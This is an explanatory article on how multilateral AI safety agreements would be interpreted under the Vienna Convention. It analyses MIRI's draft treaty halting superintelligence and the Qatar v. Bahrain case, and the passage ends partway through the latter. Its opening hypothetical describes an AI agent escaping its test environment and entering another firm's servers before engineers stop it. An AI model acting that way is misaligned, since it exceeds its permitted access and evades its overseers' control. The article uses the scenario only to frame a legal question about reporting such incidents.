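# Interpreting multilateral AI safety agreements: drafting history versus treaty text

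## How a treaty gets its meaning

Treaty interpretation means deciding what a treaty requires of the states that have joined it. This is difficult when two of those states read the text differently and a record of the negotiations supports only one reading. The rules of international law for such cases give that record a smaller role than a newcomer might expect.

Suppose a group of states agree to notify one another of any "serious AI incident". In one of them, a company's AI agent escapes its test environment and gets into another firm's servers, but engineers stop it before it does any damage. The government doesn't notify the other states because it takes "incident" to mean an event that causes harm. A second government thinks the word includes near misses. The minutes of the talks show that an early draft said "serious AI incident causing damage" and that the delegates deleted "causing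 damage". Whether those minutes help the second government depends on Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) (the Vienna Convention).

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which went to governments in 1966. The accompanying commentary is still the best guide to the reasoning behind the rules.

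### The general rule

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission presumed that the signed text expresses what the parties intended, so the interpreter starts from the text and does not separately investigate what the negotiators had in mind. Starting from the text helps only modestly with the word "incident", because people use it for both close calls and disasters.

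Context means first of all the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes. If an annex to the example treaty listed "attempted escape from a test environment" among its illustrations, the first government would have almost no argument left. Context also includes two kinds of document outside the treaty: an agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty's conclusion, and an instrument that one or more of them made in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty.

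A treaty's object and purpose is what the treaty is for, and the preamble is the usual place to look for it. A preamble about warning other states before harm spreads would favour the wider reading of "incident". The International Law Commission says in its commentary that when one reading lets a treaty have its proper effects and another does not, good faith calls for the first. The Commission also limits this argument, citing an advisory opinion on the peace treaties after the Second World War. In that opinion, the International Court of Justice (the UN's principal court) refused to give the treaties' dispute clauses a meaning contrary to their letter and spirit, because that would be revising the treaties.

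What the parties do after they conclude the treaty also counts. Article 31(3) directs the interpreter to take account of any subsequent agreement between them about its interpretation, subsequent practice that establishes their agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. It is hard to show that practice establishes agreement. If each party had either reported near misses for five years or seen others do so and accepted it as what the treaty required, that practice would be strong evidence for the second government, whose own reporting alone would prove very little. The International Law Commission dropped the word "all" before "parties" from an earlier draft, but only to make clear that a state can accept a practice without engaging in it.

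Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning, rather than its ordinary one, if the parties intended it. Some members of the Commission thought the paragraph unnecessary, because the context usually shows that a term is technical, and the technical sense is then its ordinary meaning in that context. Others wanted the paragraph because it puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the special meaning. They had in mind the 1933 Eastern Greenland case, in which Norway argued that "Greenland" in certain old documents meant only the colonised part of the island. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, started from the name's meaning on maps and required Norway to prove otherwise. AI treaties will probably raise this point often, since engineers and diplomats use many of the same words differently. In civil aviation, for example,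 "incident" has a technical sense that covers events which could have affected safety. A government that wanted that sense to apply in an AI treaty would have to show that the other parties had intended it too.

The International Law Commission wrote of throwing all these elements "into the crucible", where their interaction gives the legal meaning, so their order is not a ranking. The Commission made the heading "General rule" singular to reflect that interaction.

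### When drafting history counts

Article 32 classes drafting history, together with the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty, as a supplementary means of interpretation, separate from those in Article 31. An interpreter may use drafting history to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

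The International Law Commission gave two reasons for treating drafting history as secondary. First, everything listed in Article 31 relates to an agreement that the parties had already put into words, whereas negotiating papers date from before they had agreed. Second, the records of treaty talks are in many cases "incomplete or misleading". At the Vienna conference, the United States proposed giving drafting history the same weight as the text, but a large majority of states voted against the proposal.

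In treaty interpretation, a word with two dictionary senses is ambiguous, and so justifies turning to the drafting history, only if neither the context nor the purpose settles which sense applies. The International Court of Justice considered such a word in its 2002 judgment on two small islands off Borneo. Britain and the Netherlands had agreed in 1891 on a boundary running "across" the island of Sebatik. Indonesia argued that the line continued out to sea, and Malaysia argued that it stopped at the coast. The judges found that the word could bear either meaning. They used the context and purpose of the 1891 treaty to conclude that the line stopped at the coast, then consulted the drafting history for confirmation.

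The exception for manifestly absurd results is even narrower. The International Law Commission noted that the court had rarely set aside an ordinary meaning as absurd, and it wrote "manifestly" into the rule so that the exception would not weaken the authority of the text. A drafting error that turned a prohibition into a permission would probably qualify, but a result that one party merely finds unwise or expensive would not.

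In the example, the second government can use the minutes in two ways. It can argue that the ordinary meaning of "incident" already covers near misses and offer the deleted words as confirmation. Or it can argue that the term remains ambiguous after a full reading under Article 31, in which case the deletion may decide its meaning. The case is harder when the drafting history points against a text that seems clear. Lawyers still dispute whether the history may then correct the text, a question Schwebel took up in *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm* while a judge of the International Court.

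In practice, it is hard to enforce the distinction between using the negotiating record to confirm a treaty's meaning and using it to determine that meaning. Lawyers for both sides submit the record to the judges with all their other material, and nobody can tell afterwards which document shaped a judge's first impression. Members of the Commission raised this objection while drafting the rule, and it seems fair. Article 32 does, however, control the reasoning that a court can publish. A judge who relies on the record has to explain either how it fits the text or why the text did not settle the question.

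### Which records count, and for how much

The Vienna Convention does not define drafting history. The International Law Commission considered a definition but decided that it might only exclude relevant evidence. The category is generally accepted to include successive drafts, proposals and amendments, official minutes, delegates' statements, diplomatic notes exchanged by the negotiators, and uncontested explanations by the chair of a drafting committee. Courts have also used the work of expert bodies, such as the Commission's own commentary, where it clearly shaped the final wording.

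One delegation's private notes are weak evidence of what a treaty means. The International Court of Justice has occasionally looked at such papers, including a state's own summary of negotiations in the 1994 case between Libya and Chad. Commentators have rightly criticised this practice, since the interpreter is looking for an intention that the parties shared. Other delegations could have contradicted a draft that circulated to everyone or a statement made in open session, so their silence is at least somewhat informative. A private memorandum shows what one government believed, or what its delegates wanted it to believe. It may be most useful as evidence against the state that wrote it, if that state later argues for a reading that its own negotiators had ruled out.

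Even shared records need careful reading. The delegates in the example struck out "causing damage", which looks like a decision to cover near misses, but some may have voted for the deletion because they thought "serious" already implied damage. A minute recording the reason for the change would be much stronger evidence than the two drafts alone. A record's silence about a reading is weaker evidence still, because minutes rarely capture everything that negotiators said to one another. Even so, in the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice rejected a reading partly because nobody had put it forward in the negotiations.

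States that join a treaty later took no part in negotiating it. In a 1929 case about the river Oder, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to consider the drafting history of the Treaty of Versailles because three of the states in the case had not taken part in that conference. The International Law Commission doubted that this reflected actual practice and declined to make it a rule, reasoning that a state can ask to see the record before it joins. This reasoning holds only if someone kept a record and is willing to share it.

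### Several languages, one treaty

Many treaties have authentic texts, meaning texts the parties have made legally authoritative, in more than one language. Under Article 33, these texts have equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the interpreter presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each. If the texts appear to differ in meaning and Articles 31 and 32 do not resolve the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

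The International Law Commission remarked that few multilingual treaties of any length are free of discrepancies, and that a second language can clear up a doubt as easily as create one. A Chinese text of the example treaty might use *shìjiàn*, a broad word for an event, which would support the wider reading of the English, or *shìgù*, which is closer to "accident" and would support the narrower reading. States sometimes avoid the problem by naming a master text, as Japan and Ethiopia did in 1957 when they signed a treaty in Japanese, Amharic and French and gave the French text priority if the texts diverged. Even then, an interpreter has to decide how large a difference must be before the master text prevails, and tribunals have not been consistent about this.

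### Statements that states attach to a treaty

Governments often add statements of their own when they sign or ratify. Their legal effect depends on what a statement does, whatever its title.

A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state claims to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision for itself. If the first government ratified on the condition that it would report only incidents involving deaths, that would be a reservation, even under the heading "understanding". Other states may object, and ordinarily a state that does not object within twelve months is treated as accepting the reservation. An accepted reservation applies to both sides, so the reserving state could not demand fuller reports from its partners than it gives them. If a treaty among a small group makes sense only when every party applies the whole text, all parties must accept a reservation. A treaty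 can also prohibit reservations altogether.

In an interpretative declaration, a state says how it reads a provision without claiming to change the obligation. An example is "We understand 'incident' to mean an event that causes damage", provided the text can support that reading. The declaration is evidence of that state's view, but it becomes part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as an instrument related to the treaty. The International Law Commission was firm that this requirement applies to every unilateral document. The other parties' silence is therefore a poor basis for relying on a declaration, since the rule that treats twelve months without objection as acceptance applies only to reservations.

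An agreed statement is a text that negotiators adopt together with a treaty to settle how a provision should be read. Because all of them have agreed to it, it counts as context under Article 31, and the conditions in Article 32 do not apply. The International Court went further in the 1952 Ambatielos case, where it treated a declaration that Britain and Greece had made alongside their commercial treaty as an integral part of that treaty. If one delegate says "near misses count as incidents" and the remark is recorded in the minutes, it is supplementary evidence, but if all the delegations adopt that sentence as an agreed statement, it is close to conclusive.

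### Who interprets

The parties are the first to interpret a treaty, because each must decide how to comply with it. One party's reading does not bind the others. If all the parties agree on a reading, it becomes what the International Law Commission called an authentic interpretation, and any later interpreter must read it into the treaty.

Some treaties set up a body to supervise them. For instance, the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2010, the International Court of Justice said it would give great weight to the committee's interpretations, though it had no duty to follow them. The authority of such a body depends on what the parties gave it in the treaty.

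An international court can rule only if the states concerned have consented to its jurisdiction, through a clause in the treaty, a special agreement or a general declaration. None of the United States, China and Russia has a general declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Governments would therefore probably have to settle a dispute among the three over an AI treaty themselves, unless the treaty provided for a court or an arbitral tribunal.

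National courts interpret treaties in domestic cases, and they do not always follow the Vienna Convention's order. In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a passenger's hearing loss during a normal landing was an "accident" under the Warsaw Convention on air travel. The justices freely consulted the negotiating history and the treaty parties' later conduct, and held that the hearing loss was not an accident.

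### Which states the rules bind

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had 118 state parties in February 2026, according to its Wikipedia article. Russia is a party through the Soviet Union's 1986 accession, and China joined in 1997. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it.

The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but the Convention's rules of interpretation still apply to it as customary international law. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Article 38 of the Convention allows for a treaty rule to bind non-parties as custom, and the International Law Commission added that the obligation then comes from custom, not from the treaty. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly held that the rules of interpretation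 are custom. It applied them in 2004 in the Avena case, which Mexico brought against the United States over Mexican nationals on death row. American officials also accept much of the Convention as custom. The United States, China and Russia would therefore argue about an AI treaty under broadly the same rules, though they might still reach different answers.

### Treaties and pledges

All of this applies to treaties, which the Vienna Convention defines as written agreements between states, governed by international law, whatever the document is called. Much of what governments and companies have recently signed or announced about AI falls outside this definition.

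The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the clearest case. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) President Trump signed it with six company leaders, whom IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to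 Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

No other state is a party to the accord, and international law does not govern it, so Articles 31 to 33 do not apply. If Meta and Anthropic disagreed about what makes an auditor independent, neither could invoke the accord's drafts under Article 32. The signatories noted that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations later, in which case American rules for interpreting statutes and regulations would apply.

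The understandings between Washington and Beijing come closer to being treaties, because two states made them. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two accounts of that meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a much more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An oral understanding is not a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines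 the term, and without an agreed text there is no ordinary meaning to start from.

The US and China have also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Tribune's commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) pointed out that they have no shared definition of such an incident, so a dispute like the invented one over near misses could plausibly arise.

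In early December 2026, no binding treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable models) was in force, and there was no public sign of formal negotiations on one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it but does not limit what developers may build, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, is a forum for cooperation. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risk. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, saw little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development and proposed an international standards body instead.

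Talks on autonomous weapons are slightly further along. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after a week in Geneva, states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. In UN usage, "elaborate" can mean either drafting a treaty or discussing one in more detail. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and allowed that the glass might be half full or half empty.

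## A draft agreement to halt superintelligence, and four ways to misread it

No state has adopted a treaty that limits frontier AI, but several researchers have written one. In November 2025, four members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement with fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that states should prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The draft agreement has definitions, numerical limits, a procedure for disputes and published notes on each article, so it is a good test of the rules for reading treaties.

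The authors offer the draft agreement only as an example. They expect that states would spread its contents over several agreements, that diplomats and experts would negotiate the terms, and that annexes would supply much of the detail. They call their numbers guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, warns that its authors are not "well-versed in international law". Real negotiators would probably catch some of the gaps described below, though professionals have left similar ones in treaties now in force.

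### The limits and the council

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a new model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training comes afterwards and makes the model better at particular tasks or changes how it behaves. The draft agreement limits both by the number of arithmetic operations they take, measured in FLOP. Under Article IV:

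- Each party bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Each party bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.
- Each party reports any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and the run can start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing.

Smaller runs need no permission. The top limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because many developers have published the parameters and nobody can recall them, but the agreement would stop large changes to them through post-training. A developer with a strong existing model would therefore gain most from a permissive reading of the post-training limit.

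Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other learning methods, and its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Post-training is "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", and also any training of a model that existed before the agreement entered into force. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI so far beyond human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

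A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. It could change the thresholds and many of the definitions, and in an emergency its Director-General could immediately change a threshold for thirty days. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its two initial members, would oversee the technical body. Either country could veto the body's decisions, and the council would act only by consensus, so a dispute between the two could end in deadlock.

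### From a query to the use of force

Under Article XI, a government that suspects a breach first notifies the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and 5 days to clarify the matter. The authors modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, but chose a shorter period because AI develops so fast. If the answer does not resolve the concern, the first government can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. A council that finds a violation can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft agreement does not provide for a court. Five days is very little time to search an archive, so a government that wanted to rely on drafting history would need to have it ready.

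Article XII covers protective actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party can take them without waiting for the council if there is credible evidence that someone is breaking the agreement through activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI, and if the action is necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions come first. The council reviews each action afterwards, and the other parties agree not to treat a proper one as aggression. This clause probably could not make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful, since the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, but a government that had decided to act would cite it.

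A disagreement about how operations were counted could reach Article XII quickly because of a presumption in Article II. If AI development breaks the Article IV limits without the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence, and the draft has no provision for rebutting this. A developer that miscounted its operations would be in the same legal position as one trying to build superintelligence, and its government could not use lack of intent as a defence.

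The inspectors offer some protection. Every disputed run discussed below that has a FLOP figure exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would have to declare it, and an inspector who favoured a strict reading could refuse approval. But the inspectors rely on the developer's own estimate of the total, and an estimate that omits some operations may look normal unless someone asks what it covers. Another difficulty is that the agreement leaves groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Under the paper's assumptions about speed, such a group would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about ten weeks to reach 10^23.

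### Does generated text count?

Scher and colleagues prefer numerical caps partly because they prevent "disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". A cap prevents such disputes only if the parties agree on what to count. The facts and figures in the four disputes that follow are hypothetical, and the governments argue only from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, without drafting history.

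In the first dispute, a developer post-trains a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a set of problems, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The model has 10^11 active parameters, meaning it uses that many for each token (a word or part of a word). It writes 5×10^11 tokens, and the developer trains on a quarter of them.

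By the usual approximation, generating one token takes 2 operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes 6, because running the model forwards takes 2 and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes another 4.

| Step | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 5×10^11 | 2 | 1×10^23 |
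| Updating the parameters | 1.25×10^11 | 6 | 7.5×10^22 |
| Both steps | | | 1.75×10^23 |

The limit is 10^23 FLOP, so the run is lawful if only the updates count and banned if both steps do.

The developer's government would first argue that generating text is not training, because a training run "optimizes" parameters and generating text does not change them. Engineers call this inference, which the draft agreement treats differently from training. Article VII, for instance, lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The developer could also have generated all the text first, stored it and trained on it a month later. Few people would call the first step training, and it would be strange if the same computation became unlawful because the developer did not pause between the steps. The government could add that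 Article II mentions "data generation" in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but not in its definition of a training run.

The other government would reply that the definition covers a whole "computational process" and lists reinforcement learning as an example. The attempts are part of that process, since without them there would be nothing to score. Self-play, also listed, consists largely of a system generating games against itself. Article II also bases the FLOP count on the number of operations done, with no exception for any kind. As for the purpose, a count that left out the attempts would miss more than half of the computing used to make this model more capable.

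For a run like this one, the second government probably has the better argument, because the definition names the method. Its argument weakens as the writing of the text and the updating of the model become more separate. For example, a developer that trains on text another company's model wrote last year is hardly carrying out a single process. The draft agreement has no rule for the cases in between, and a well-advised developer would design its run to be one of them.

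### Four runs or one?

Suppose a developer post-trains an existing model four times, using 9×10^22 FLOP each time. Each run is below the limit, but the four together use 3.6×10^23 FLOP.

Article IV bans "any post-training run exceeding" the threshold, in the singular, and each of the four runs is under it. Article V, on chip clusters, supports this reading. In it, the parties promise not to split up their chips to evade the rules. Article IV has no such promise about runs, though the drafters evidently knew how to write one. Adding runs together would also cause problems with models that anyone can download. If one company post-trained such a model and published the result, and a second company in another country continued from there, the second could break the limit because of the first company's work, and might have no way of finding out how much the first had done.

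Yet if each run is counted separately, the limit achieves very little, because a developer could avoid it by stopping and restarting. Good faith therefore favours adding the runs together, and the wording allows this, since four stages of a single plan, each starting from the parameters the last one produced, can reasonably be called one process. Article VIII also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", so evasion was clearly a concern. At least one specialist, Finke (2026), has taken the limit to apply to the model as a whole. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* bases an analysis on the draft agreement's method and describes it as a limit on the computing power used in "training an AI". That paraphrase has no standing under Article 31, but it suggests that the reading is natural.

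A developer that had planned all four runs together would struggle to defend them. If a year and a change of goals separated each run from the next, adding them up would start to look like revising the treaty. A rule would need to set a period after which the count restarts and say who keeps the record when a model changes hands, but the draft agreement does neither.

### Learning without training

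Some AI systems can improve while their parameters stay the same. For example, an agent could keep a record of what worked and what failed, consult it before each new task, and become far better at designing machine learning experiments over six months.

Giving a system notes to read before it answers is not training under the agreement's definitions, so Article IV would not apply however much computing was involved. Article II excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, "such as prompting", from the methods used to create frontier models, and the notes are in effect a long prompt.

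A government alarmed by the agent could try to stretch the word "parameters". Article II describes them as specifications of how information moves through a neural network, and gives weights and biases only as examples. If the agent stored its memory as arrays of numbers that feed directly into the network's inner layers, and a learning method tuned those numbers, they would fit the description fairly well, though ordinary written notes would not. The government could also rely on provisions other than Article IV. The definition of AI covers systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance", the research restrictions in Article VIII extend beyond machine learning, and Article I covers any activity that materially advances toward ASI. The government would then have to show that the agent, or the research behind it, does so.

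If the memory consists of written notes, the better reading is that the training limits do not apply, even though this leaves a gap in the agreement. The agreement's purpose cannot justify extending the limits, because the words "optimizes an AI's parameters" cannot be read to cover written notes. Closing the gap requires a new definition, which the technical body can propose and either council member can veto. Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their notes on Article XIII, where they mention that new ways of prompting might make an old model perform much better and that they want the technical body to watch for this.

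### "Materially advance toward ASI"

Under Article I, the parties agree not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", a phrase the draft never defines. Article VIII restricts "only" research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification.

Suppose a company finds a way to make small models follow complicated instructions more reliably. It regards this as safety research, and all its training runs are below 10^22 FLOP. But a model that follows instructions more reliably is also better at long tasks, including AI research.

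The company's government would point out that "materially" normally means to a significant degree. That sense fits the first item on the list of restricted research, which concerns methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. The words "as described in this Agreement" tie Article I to the activities set out in later articles, and Article IV leaves small runs free of oversight. The preamble also commits the parties to preserving access to the benefits of AI.

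A government that reads the agreement more strictly would quote Article I's reason for the ban, which is uncertainty about when further progress would produce ASI. Without knowing how far away ASI is, nobody can be confident that a step towards it is too small to matter. The definition of dangerous AI activities covers precursor steps, and the list of restricted research begins with "includes", so a method that is not on the list can still be restricted. Lawyers also call a fact "material" when it is merely relevant enough to affect a decision.

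The ordinary meaning favours the first government's reading, but neither reading is unreasonable, and Article 31 gives no way to choose between them. The phrase is hard to apply partly because it refers to progress towards a system that the draft agreement defines by its ability to destroy humanity, and the authors concede that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it has been trained. They propose that a division of the technical body decide what counts as restricted research and answer questions from researchers and governments, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. In practice, its rulings would probably determine most of what the phrase means.

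### A counting rule that works

Developers often train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because chips process shorter numbers faster, though the shorter numbers are less precise. This could have caused another dispute. Suppose a post-training run takes 1.5×10^23 operations on 8-bit numbers. The developer might count two of these as one 16-bit operation, which would bring the total down to 7.5×10^22 and under the limit. Another government might count every operation equally.

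Under Article II, the parties count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so this run counts as 1.5×10^23 FLOP and is unlawful. Conversely, a run of 6×10^22 operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2×10^23 if each is worth two 16-bit operations. The draft agreement does not state that conversion rate, but a formula in the same article weights a chip's capacity by the length of the numbers it multiplies, which suggests the same rate. The drafters had seen that there were two ways to count and chose between them in the text. They could have done the same for generated text and repeated runs.

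### How other proposals define the limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, also starts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and it requires states to regulate development above 10^21. Its ban applies to AI systems, whereas the MIRI text bans training runs. That wording would make it hard to treat four runs on one model separately, because the limit applies to the computing used to develop the system. Miotti and Wasil also define compute to include the resources for both training and running a model, which would help a government that wanted to count the computing used to generate text. Their draft is weaker on number formats, because it defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting the shorter formats that developers mostly use.

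*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is a policy proposal, with no treaty articles, for a "pause button" on large training runs. It describes total compute as the FLOP "used during training". A government could argue that text a model writes in the middle of reinforcement learning is generated during training, even if writing it is not itself training.

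A treaty can set a threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. The MIRI text uses both, since its rule on clusters of more than 16 H100s limits computing capacity. A capacity limit avoids the first two disputes because inspectors can count chips without deciding what training is, but counting chips does not show what they were used for.

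Koopmanschap and Barten examined technical feasibility rather than the legal questions, but one of their findings bears on the choice between readings. They argue that hidden facilities become harder to detect as the computing needed for a violation falls, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Strict counting has a similar effect to a lower threshold, so it makes the rule harder to enforce. If generated text counts in the reinforcement learning example, a cluster less than half the size could break the limit in the same time.

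### What the authors' notes would be worth

If states adopted the MIRI text word for word, both governments in any of these disputes would search the authors' notes for support. The notes would not be part of the context under Article 31, because the authors are private researchers and no state asked them to write.

The notes have a stronger case under Article 32. If the delegates had the annotated draft in front of them when they negotiated, the notes could reasonably count as drafting history. The nearest precedent is the International Law Commission's commentary, although the Commission is a UN body and governments comment on its drafts before adopting them. If the delegates worked from a copy without the notes, the notes would be little more than expert opinion. States could remove the doubt by adopting the notes as an agreed statement, but they would need to read them closely first.

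The notes support the strict reading on repeated runs. According to the notes, Article IV sets its thresholds by "the total operations used to train an AI", and the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications of existing models. Both remarks fit counting operations per model better than counting them per run. An interpreter who had already reached that view under Article 31 could cite them as confirmation.

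The notes describe a broader restriction on research than the text does. Article VIII applies to research that would "materially" advance toward ASI, but the authors explain in their notes that research is restricted if it "advances AI capabilities or performance", without requiring the advance to be material. Elsewhere in the paper they say that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible. Each government in the dispute over "materially" could therefore quote the paper in support of its own reading.

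Other records of the authors' thinking are weaker evidence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before publication, Scher (2025) said that colleagues had not reviewed the slides and might disagree with parts of them, so the talk resembles one delegate's private notes. The version on the book's website has a fifteen-member council and treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval of a medium-sized run, whereas the MIRI text requires written consent. Such a change can be good evidence of intention, but the web page is undated, so an interpreter would first have to establish which wording replaced the other.

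The authors' notes and the treaty text conflict most sharply over the post-training limit. The authors write in their notes that the ban above 10^23 FLOP "is meant to apply" to models created before the agreement entered into force. Article II is wider, because it defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training and adds the training of older models as a further case. The definition of the threshold mentions older models only as an example. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also gives the limit without an exception for new models.

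Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 4×10^23 FLOP after the agreement enters into force, then post-trains it with another 2×10^23. The total is well below 10^24, so inspectors could approve both steps if the notes are right, but the text bans the second step. That result is a little odd, since the developer could have applied to spend the whole 6×10^23 on pre-training, but it is not manifestly absurd, because a state might have good reasons to want tighter control of post-training. The text is not ambiguous either. The developer's government would have to argue that drafting history can override words that seem clear, and Article 32 offers very little support for that argument.

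## Qatar v. Bahrain: can drafting history correct a text that seems clear?

The best-known attempt to use drafting history against a text that judges found clear was Bahrain's, in a 1990s case against Qatar. Bahrain lost by ten votes to five. The case is a good test because the agreement was short and both governments knew exactly which words they had changed and who had asked for the change.

### The Doha Minutes

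Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar Islands and two shoals in the Gulf, and they had no agreed maritime boundary. Bahrain also claimed Zubarah, on the coast of Qatar. The King of Saudi Arabia began mediating in 1976, and in December 1987 both rulers accepted his proposal to refer "all the disputed matters" to the International Court of Justice. A committee of the three states spent 1988 trying to write a special agreement, the document two states use to bring a dispute to the court jointly, but could not agree on its contents. Bahrain proposed a neutral description of the dispute, the "Bahraini formula", which began "The Parties request the Court to decide".

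The matter came up again in December 1990 at a summit of Gulf states in Doha. Oman supplied a draft under which Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which "either of the two parties may submit the matter" to the court. Bahrain asked to replace "either of the two parties" with the Arabic *al-tarafan*, "the two parties", and Qatar accepted. Qatar had the ministers add that any submission would be in accordance with the Bahraini formula, and Bahrain then added "and with the procedures consequent on it". The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the result on 25 December under the heading "Minutes". The mediation failed, and in July 1991 Qatar brought a case alone.

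Bahrain's first defence was that the Minutes were not a treaty. Its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was making a binding commitment, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have made one by signature alone. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence by fifteen votes to one in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The judges thought it unnecessary to ask what either minister had intended, because both had signed a text that recorded commitments by their governments. They then gave the two states five months to submit the whole dispute, jointly or separately. After three meetings in London produced no agreement, Qatar again acted alone.

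### How the court read "the two parties"

The International Court of Justice still had to decide whether one state could sue without the other. It did so in a second judgment with the same title, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1995). Neither state had joined the Vienna Convention, so the judges applied its rules as customary international law. Both sides accepted that translation could not settle the matter. The Arabic dual form shows that there are two parties, but not whether they must act together or may each act alone.

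The judges began with the verb "may", which ordinarily gives someone an option or a right. The parties could use this right "once that period has elapsed", which the judges took to mean as soon as May 1991 was over. The two states could not have used a right to file only jointly that soon, because they would first have had to negotiate a special agreement. Joint filing had also been open to them all along, without result, so a clause that merely allowed it again would have added nothing to an agreement meant to move the dispute forward.

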